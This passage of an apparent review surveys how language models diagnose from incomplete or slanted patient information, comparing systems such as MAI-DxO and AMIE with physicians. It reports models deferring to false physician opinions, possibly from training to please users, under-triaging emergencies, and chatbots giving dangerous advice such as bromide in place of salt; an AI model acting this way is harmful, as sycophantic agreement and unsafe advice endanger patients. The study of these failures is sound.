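| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 74.1 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 68.2 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 63.5 | 49.4 |

When patients invented symptoms, accuracy fell by 19 to 31 points, roughly two to three times as much as when they concealed information. The models still uncovered nearly as many true facts as they did with cooperative patients, so the invented symptoms must have misled them. Patients who occasionally contradicted themselves lowered accuracy by only three points on average.

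When patients both invented and concealed information, average accuracy was 40%, lower than the 49% or so expected if the two effects were independent. A likely reason is that the facts a patient conceals are often the ones that would have shown the invented story to be false.

These simulations are a severe test because the patient never backs down and the false symptoms are designed to mislead. The models also had to rely on conversation alone, without an examination or laboratory test that might have contradicted the patient. The results show that asking the same unreliable patient more questions doesn't correct a false story. The simulations didn't test how well a system would do if it could check the story independently.

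### When the facts are true but slanted

A patient can mislead a system without saying anything false. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated patients who had already decided what was wrong with them. For each of 1,273 MedQA cases, they used the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's belief. The patient emphasised whatever fitted that belief and played down the rest, but did not leave out relevant facts. After three rounds of conversation, the model chose from four possible answers.

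Without the bias, each of the six models scored within six points of its accuracy on the written case. That gap is much smaller than in the tests described earlier, such as CRAFT-MD, where GPT-4 lost 19 points in conversation. This is probably because the simulated patient in this study opened with a detailed account that included test results, so the models had little left to find out. The study therefore isolates the effect of the bias but does not show that ordinary conversations are easy.

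The researchers also gave the finished conversation to a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model holding the conversation | Unbiased patient | Biased patient | Unbiased patient, o1-mini diagnoses | Biased patient, o1-mini diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
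| GPT-4o Mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 78.3 | 65.8 |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points with biased patients, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing. The share of errors that matched the patient's belief ranged from 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the models had picked at random among the three wrong answers, a third of their errors would have matched.

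Better instructions helped only a little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them about patient bias or telling them to separate objective facts from opinions helped some models and hurt others. Making the models' word choices less random did not help.

Zuo and colleagues report that the second model recovered about 90% to 140% of the lost accuracy for every model except GPT-4o. These percentages are misleading because o1-mini was better at diagnosis even with unbiased patients. Bias still lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points when o1-mini diagnosed from another model's conversation (last two columns of the table). When o1-mini held the conversation itself, its accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. The first model's replies may have reinforced the patient's belief and made the conversation that o1-mini read more slanted.

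These models are all old now, and current ones may resist this kind of bias better, as o1-mini did. Stronger reasoning can help because the contrary facts are still in the conversation. The newer models' losses in Luo and colleagues' study suggest that it helps less against invented symptoms, since the conversation may contain nothing that proves those symptoms false. Zuo and colleagues also acknowledge that their patient's fixed belief is stronger than most real patients' bias.

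Patients can also slant an account in the other direction, by playing down an emergency. *MTDiag (2026)* cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI consumer product, underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergencies. Its recommendations changed when patients minimised their symptoms.

Professionals can also slant the information a model receives. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, told eight models that other physicians had rejected the correct answer. The models made more errors when the claim was definite ("ruled out") than when it was hedged ("might not be"), and when it was attributed to experienced doctors. GPT-4o was affected most. The accuracy of some small open models hardly changed or even improved, perhaps because the prompt mentioned the correct answer.

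The test's wording probably makes the models look easier to mislead than they are. At least some prompts told the model to choose an answer "accordingly", so a model that adopted the false opinion was partly following an instruction. Lim and colleagues suspect that training models to satisfy users makes them agree too readily, which would explain why the more polished commercial models were easier to mislead.

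The same study removed one category of information at a time from the questions. On MedQA, accuracy fell most without examination findings or test results, much as MedClarify's developers found with their own cases. On Medbullets, a harder set of questions, the patient's history mattered most. Demographic details such as age and sex made little difference on MedQA but were the second most important category on Medbullets. A short list of essential facts that works for simple cases may therefore omit information needed for difficult ones.

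## How do AI systems compare with doctors in step-by-step workups?

Most of the accuracy losses described so far were measured by comparing the same model's results on complete and incomplete cases. To judge how serious those losses are, we also need to know how doctors would do with the same missing information. AgentClinic's three physicians were too few to show this. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft compared AI systems with a larger group of doctors. They built a test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), and a diagnostic system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Doctors and AI systems took the same test and had to ask for every fact beyond the opening summary.

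### How SDBench works

The original test contains 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published between 2017 and 2025 as diagnostic puzzles for doctors. Each starts with two or three sentences. One summary describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on a scan and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood. At each turn, the doctor or AI system can do one of three things:

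1. ask questions about the patient's history or physical examination
2. order tests, naming each one ("complete blood count", not "blood work")
3. give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, answers the requests. It has the whole published case, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that doctors wrote. It reveals a scan only when someone orders that scan, refuses vague requests, and does not interpret results or offer hints.

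A second language model, OpenAI's o3, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 5 means the diagnosis matches the published one or is more specific. A 4 means the main disease is right but a lesser detail is missing or slightly off, so treatment would hardly change. A 3 means the answer is in the right general category but has a major error, and a 1 means it would probably lead to harmful care. Only 4 and 5 count as correct. Microsoft's own physicians checked 112 of o3's decisions and disagreed with five, four of which they considered too strict.

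Every workup also has a price. Consecutive questions count as one doctor's visit, which costs $300 however many questions it includes. Ordering a test ends the visit. The program converts each test into a standard billing code and looks up what a large American health system charged for it in 2023. The price serves as a rough proxy for other burdens, such as discomfort and delay, but a cheap test can still be painful.

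### The simulated panel

MAI-DxO uses one language model to simulate five doctors. It needs no retraining, so Nori and colleagues could run it with models from several companies.

| Member | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses |
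| Dr. Challenger | Looks for contrary evidence and for tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis |
| Dr. Stewardship | Proposes cheaper substitutes and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent |

The five simulated doctors debate, then agree whether to ask questions, order tests or diagnose. They diagnose only when their certainty passes a threshold. Their tasks resemble the calculations described earlier, since Dr. Test-Chooser looks for information and Dr. Stewardship weighs the burden of getting it. But the panel follows written instructions and doesn't calculate expected information gain, and its probabilities are the language model's own estimates.

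In a published transcript, the panel assessed a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. After 15 questions, it ranked IgG4-related disease first, Erdheim-Chester disease second, and lymphoma third. IgG4-related disease is an immune disorder that scars organs and often raises blood levels of the antibody IgG4. Erdheim-Chester disease is a rare condition in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues. Dr. Challenger noted that signs of disease in the bones would favour Erdheim-Chester, but that an IgG4 test was quicker and cheaper. The IgG4 level was normal, so the panel moved Erdheim-Chester to the top of its list and ordered a tissue sample and X-rays of the leg bones.

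### The first result, in June 2025

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians typed their questions and orders into a chat window and could not use search engines, language models or other outside sources. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had set aside while building the panel, whereas the AI figures in the table cover all 304 cases.

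| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* presented this as an accuracy more than four times that of experienced physicians. The panel without a budget was right 83.9% of the time on the 56 cases that the physicians saw, so the different sets of cases did not create the gap. Most of those 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not simply have remembered the answers.

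The conditions the doctors worked under probably widened the gap. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to finish as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, though the original reports run to several pages. The best physician got 41% right, about twice the group's average, and physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate.

### The *Science* paper of October 2026

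Microsoft published the peer-reviewed version in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced it the same day in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The new version addressed two of the main complaints about the first by letting some physicians consult references, including textbooks and the internet, and by including a second set of cases closer to everyday emergency work. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *Top Journal Vindicates the "AI Doctor"* (2026), gives these results for the 304 NEJM cases.

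| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | about 22% | not given |
| Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Panel using GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| Panel with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Physicians with references scored about 14 points higher than those without, so the ban on references explains part of the original gap. Most of the gap remains, since the panel still scored 47 points higher than the physicians with references.

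The second set has 325 emergency patients. The cases come from MIMIC, a collection of anonymised hospital records, according to the project page, *SDBench* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues. MAI-DxO was right for about 80% of the patients and physicians for about 47%. The system did almost as well as on the NEJM puzzles and the doctors did better, so its lead narrowed to 33 points.

Doctors got 47% of the more typical cases right, whereas the Swiss general practitioners in the study by Verdon and colleagues got roughly 82% right for chest pain. The Swiss doctors' task was simpler because their patients were less ill and in the same room, and "strained muscle" is an easier answer than the full diagnosis of someone sick enough to enter hospital. The 47% comes from a hard written exercise, so it should not be read as the rate at which emergency doctors diagnose correctly.

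On the NEJM cases, the panel with a budget spent less than half as much as physicians with references, while the ordinary panel spent $705 more per case than those physicians. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report, states that the panel's workups cost less than doctors', but on these cases that is true only of the panel with a budget.

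The panel's advantage is clearer in the cost per correct diagnosis, which was about $13,100 for physicians with references and about $6,500 for the ordinary panel. This measure still leaves out what happens after a wrong diagnosis, when a real patient would have more tests and perhaps the wrong treatment.

### How much the panel adds

GPT-5 alone scored about 43 points higher than physicians who had references. The panel added 4.3 points, less than a tenth of the total lead. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, also attributes most of the performance to the underlying models.

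The panel helped weaker models more than it helped o3. In the 2025 tests, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. For o3 the gain was 3.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Only combining several panels improved o3's accuracy by a clearly significant amount, and that cost almost as much as using o3 alone.

With strong models, the panel's larger effect is on spending, cutting the average cost by 40% with o3 and 35% with GPT-5. Nori and colleagues compared the two approaches on a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. Alone, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a brain-wave recording, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel considered poisons found in the hospital from the first round and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The simulated patient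 admitted drinking it, a blood test supported this, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis for $795. A real patient might have denied drinking it, and the question would then have failed.

The *Science* paper's example is a patient with scurvy, who had months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. The panel linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test.

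In both cases the plain model stayed with its first idea, which Dr. Challenger is meant to prevent. But the experiments compared the whole panel with a very short prompt, so they can't show which member was responsible for the difference, or whether a panel was necessary. In the 2025 version, the short prompt told models to make sure they asked enough questions and requested enough tests, and did not mention cost. Some of the saving may therefore come from telling the model to keep costs down. A fairer comparison would use one model with a detailed prompt, as in the study by Thawinwisan and colleagues, but with instructions on contrary evidence and prices added.

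### Were the doctors at an unfair disadvantage?

NEJM chooses its cases because they are difficult and instructive. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asks whether the system is "finding zebras, not recognising horses" (doctors' slang for rare and common diseases). The system kept its lead on the 325 emergency cases, which partly answers the question.

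Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the NEJM patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure false alarms. The emergency cases probably include few such patients either, because they come from hospital admissions. SDBench does not penalize a system for always assuming that the patient has a serious disease. In an emergency department, where few patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, the same assumption would lead to many unnecessary scans.

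Another objection is to the choice of doctors, since a primary care physician who suspects an unusual cancer usually refers the patient to a specialist instead of completing the workup. Nori and colleagues concede this and ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or with a hospital's whole team. They argue that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases, whereas the models combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth.

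The reply is a good reason to value the system where no specialists are available. But the comparison with the care it might replace is still lopsided, because SDBench has no option to refer a patient. A physician who decides that a patient needs a rheumatologist today has made a sound decision, yet she gets no credit unless she also names the disease. Under the stopping rule described earlier, deferring is often the best choice at 40% confidence, while on SDBench guessing always scores better. The scores therefore don't measure how safely physicians or the system would handle uncertainty.

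The doctors also had no patient to examine. Physicians normally notice that someone is grey, frightened or guarding one side of the abdomen before they ask anything. In SDBench, they had to request each sign in writing and received a written description. The AI system worked under the same rule, but the format kept doctors from using a skill that a text-based system lacks. The effect on the scores is unknown. It would matter less for the NEJM puzzles, which often depend on an unusual laboratory result, than for a patient whose appearance is the main warning.

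In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object to pitting AI against doctors and argue that the aim should be tools that "make good doctors even better". The physicians in the 2025 experiment could not use AI, so the experiment provides no evidence about how doctors perform with the panel's help. A doctor working with the panel could do better than either alone, or could overrule the panel when it is right, and only trials with clinicians can show which happens.

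Even with these objections, generalists probably would not have matched the system on the written cases. Its lead of 33 to 47 points is too large, and it persisted after references and more typical patients were added. But the objections do narrow the result, which shows only that a strong language model is much better than a lone generalist at identifying a serious illness through a written interface with any test available on request.

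### Results that nobody measured

"Any test on request" is the condition that matters most for incomplete information. Doctors and models often asked for facts that the published cases did not contain, and the gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available". Nori and colleagues found that this reply was an unintended hint, because a missing result suggested that the original doctors had not needed the test and that the request would not lead toward the diagnosis. The reply also discouraged reasonable workups that differed from the published one.

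The gatekeeper therefore invents a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, and the person or system asking gets no sign that it is invented. The version used for the *Science* paper does the same.

Invented answers can make up much of a workup. In the transcript for the 63-year-old woman, labels added for readers mark which answers came from the published case. Ten of the gatekeeper's first 18 answers were invented, including the patient's medicines, job and travel history. The normal IgG4 level that led the panel to change its leading diagnosis was also invented.

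Since the gatekeeper knows the correct diagnosis, an invented result might point towards it. Nori and colleagues asked physicians to look for this in 508 replies, both real and invented. The reviewers flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none gave the diagnosis away. Such a review may still miss a subtler effect. If every invented result is consistent with the true disease, each one makes other diagnoses look slightly less likely, and a system that makes more requests gets more of this help. The physicians who worked through the cases had the same gatekeeper and would have benefited too, but they made only about 14 requests per case.

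SDBench returns a result for every properly worded request, so it doesn't test what a system would do when told that a CT scan is impossible.

The gatekeeper might be able to restore missing results without giving clues if it also withheld some results that the published case contains. "Not available" would then no longer suggest that a request was off track. This would lower everyone's scores, and comparing the drops would show whether doctors, who deal with missing results every week, lose less than the models.

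### Diagnosing from real emergency records

Brodeur and colleagues avoided invented results by using what hospital staff had written. Their paper, published in *Science* in April 2026, reports six experiments with more than 100 physicians and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. Harvard Medical School's *LLM outperformed physicians on clinical tasks spanning published cases* describes the underlying question as whether an AI system could "review a messy patient chart and decide what to do next".

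One experiment used the records of 76 real emergency patients. The AI model o1 and physicians gave second opinions at successive stages of each patient's stay, starting at triage, when staff first sort patients by urgency and know least about them. At triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or something very close to it for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% for physicians. The difference is nine patients, so chance could account for some of it.

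The model's 12-point lead is much smaller than its lead on the written exercises in the same paper, where it scored 97% against 74% for diagnostic reasoning and 89% against 34% for decisions about care. The tasks and scoring differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the smaller lead suggests that a large advantage on teaching cases may not carry over fully to ordinary hospital notes.

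Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) illustrates what such a second opinion might contribute. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improves and then gets worse, and the medical team suspects that the medicine is failing. The AI model correctly suggests that the cause is lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart. The patient's history of lupus was already in the records, so nobody had to ask a new question.

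The experiment was limited in that the model did not choose the emergency patients' tests. At each stage it read what the staff had decided to ask, measure and write down, so a nurse's good question at triage helped the model as much as it helped the physicians. The design is closer to that of Rao and colleagues, who gave models each case in fixed stages, than to SDBench. The experiment showed that o1 could reason well from an incomplete chart, but it did not test whether o1 could choose the questions and tests needed to complete one. The model also worked only from text, without a clinician to use or reject its advice.

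This experiment, however, left missing data missing. If nobody had measured a patient's lactate, the chart contained no lactate value, and no program generated a plausible one. SDBench fills in missing results, but it does test the choice of what to request, which this experiment did not allow.

Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, come closer to combining the two with a simulated emergency department in which the AI works autonomously from electronic health records. They used 574 MIMIC cases covering eight diagnoses, and compared the AI with ten physicians on 311 of them. The physicians included specialists in radiology, blood diseases and cancer as well as internists. The AI models were GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024.

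Eight diagnoses is a narrow range for an emergency department, and anyone who notices the limit can solve cases more easily. Records of past care also include results only for tests that the original staff ordered, so any simulation built on them must either reject requests for other tests, as Nori and colleagues' first gatekeeper did, or make up the results.

Much of the evidence comes from Boston. The NEJM series is the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, although at least one of its patients was in Argentina. The MIMIC records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where some of Brodeur's colleagues work and where Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on triage. Both are large teaching hospitals with specialists and scanners readily available. A system that does well on their records has had little exposure to clinics where the tests it requests are unavailable.

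## What happens with real patients and clinicians?

Most of the conversations described so far were with simulated patients. Real people leave things out, ask their own questions, and decide what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults that measured how much this matters.

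### Members of the public with a chatbot

Each participant read a scenario and imagined being the patient at home. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

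The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
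|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one in somewhat under half of responses.

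The average fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the participant's answer. Better questions from the model could directly recover only the first 26 points.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. The scenario stayed on the screen, so forgetting doesn't explain the omissions. Participants had to pick out the important facts from a description that also covered diet, habits and old illnesses, and a doctor would have helped by asking. The researchers did not report how many questions the models asked, so the study doesn't show how often the models failed to ask and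 how often participants ignored a question.

Some participants narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" One held back a fact to test the model's suggestions. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

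Participants then had trouble using the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) argues for teaching the public how to use AI health tools. That might help, but patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter, and a model can prompt every user for them.

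Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participant. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten attempts at choosing the level of care were right or all ten were wrong. Simulated users also named relevant conditions in different scenarios than people did.

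This is a reason to distrust the exact scores in the earlier sections, most of which come from simulated patients. However, the simulator here was simple and cooperative, and ones that conceal facts or ramble may behave more like people. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask for missing details more often, but it is less clear that they would help users choose among the suggestions. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might try harder or think less clearly.

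### Consumer tools in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and its users can act on its advice without a clinician seeing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends had played the symptoms down. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (the 52% mentioned earlier), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

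Those 64 responses came from only four cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with four textbook emergencies, including aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would miss emergencies in general.

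Half of the cases included test results and vital signs, and the other half gave only symptoms and history. Without the measurements, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 54.6%, mainly because ChatGPT Health became more cautious about mild illness. It sent a patient with a sore throat to a doctor in 13 of 16 responses when there was no throat swab, and in none when the swab was negative. It underestimated emergencies 47% of the time without the measurements and 56% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

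The test could not show whether ChatGPT Health would have asked for the missing facts, because the prompt required it to choose one of four letters without asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the basic version of each case to six other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). On the four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses with the original prompt and in 50% when they could answer freely. But all the free answers counted as errors recommended same-day care. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model had asked the patient to check or report.

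Conditional advice might tell a woman with asthma to go to hospital if she can't finish a sentence. This is sensible if she checks and acts on the result. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study often left even correct suggestions out of their final answers, so a test that gives full credit for conditional advice could score it too highly.

Reports of harm to individual users are harder to interpret. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet, read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it, and ate sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. One question about what he wanted the substitute for might have revealed that he planned to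 eat it. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the error, but he found their answers incomplete.

In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* (2026) quotes an alleged reply from ChatGPT, "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. Even if the allegations are true, isolated cases can't show how often chatbots give advice without asking enough questions.

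*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results from a benchmark of questions about lung disease. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in four of its 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The most direct evidence on real patients comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from Brodeur's experiment with emergency records described earlier. It tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients typed their history into a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The analysis covered the 98 who attended.

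AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and bases its questions on both. Before giving its assessment, it summarises the information it has gathered and invites the patient to correct it. It then presents possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The clinic received the transcript and a summary.

An internal medicine physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisors had instructions to stop a chat for any of four reasons:

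- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the chat
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop.

None of the 100 conversations needed stopping. This is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out an uncommon danger. Even if 3% of such conversations needed stopping, 100 in a row would still pass without a stop about one time in 20.

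Supervisors intervened three times. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In the other two cases, a supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care and corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come, respectively. The first intervention is the most relevant to incomplete information, because a physician had judged that the history AMIE took did not rule out a dangerous possibility, and an unsupervised patient would not have had that check.

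Reviewers judged most of the histories AMIE took to be good. They rated its coverage of past illnesses as inadequate in two cases, family history in four and medicines in one. In 43 cases, they considered it acceptable to leave out family history.

Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three for 75% of patients and first for 56%, so AMIE's first suggestion was wrong for nearly half of them.

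The final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE either. In 52 cases no test confirmed it, so it relied on the judgement of a clinician who may already have read AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases than in the 46 where a test had confirmed the diagnosis, perhaps because its suggestions influenced the clinician or because the cases were easier.

Reviewers who did not know who had written each list of diagnoses found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's and the clinicians'. They rated the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's diagnostic result is more impressive because it had no access to the physical examination. But the clinicians could read AMIE's transcript, so neither side's result shows what it would have achieved alone.

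AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount during the conversation whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong, so its growing confidence did not indicate that it had found the right disease. This resembles the overconfidence seen when models were tested in the laboratory, although a language model extracted the confidence figures from AMIE's internal reasoning.

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 appointments and had not managed to read AMIE's material before 16 of them. For the other 44, they found the material helpful in 75% and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, they said visits had moved from collecting facts to checking them. Some supervisors worried that clinicians might settle too early on AMIE's suggestions.

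Every patient used AMIE, so the study had no comparison group and can't show whether patients received better or faster diagnoses than they would have at an ordinary appointment. The patients were also a favourable group, because they spoke English, had a computer and came with a single complaint, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, but two such patients still started a chat because the complaint in their record was not the one they wanted to discuss.

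### A diagnostic assistant that listens in

An AI assistant can suggest questions to doctors during a consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested one with 13 family doctors from the Madrid health service. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, they could see the assistant's suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

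The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, so the gain over doctors with ordinary reference books may be smaller.

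The study did not measure whether the assistant changed the questions doctors asked. Consultations with it lasted 35 seconds longer on average, which might be because doctors asked more questions or spent time reading the screen. The gain in accuracy remained after adjusting for the extra time. The assistant's only input was the conversation, so it had no information about the patient beyond what the doctor had drawn out. The researchers have transcripts, so they could count how often doctors asked a suggested question and whether the answer led to the diagnosis.

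The assistant also produced suggestions when doctors couldn't see them, so we can compare how often a doctor's first diagnosis agreed with the assistant's suggestion when it was hidden and when it was visible.

| The assistant's main suggestion | Doctor agreed, suggestion hidden | Doctor agreed, suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

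Doctors agreed with the assistant about 17 percentage points more often when they saw its suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have been swayed by the suggestions without being able to tell the good ones from the bad. These numbers are small and unadjusted, and the increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant. It would also be misleading to blame the assistant for all 29 shared errors, since doctors often made the same mistakes without seeing its suggestions.

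The assistant appeared to help most with the hardest cases, where it added 44 points, and to do slight harm in the easiest. But the researchers classed a case as hard if doctors without the assistant did badly on it. If those doctors did badly by chance, the case would look harder and the assistant more useful than they really were.

### Advice based on a test nobody did

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of their trial in *NEJM AI*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's answers. Each then had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases.

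Physicians offered accurate AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The second group's score includes three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by an average of about 23 points in the cases where they appeared. Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

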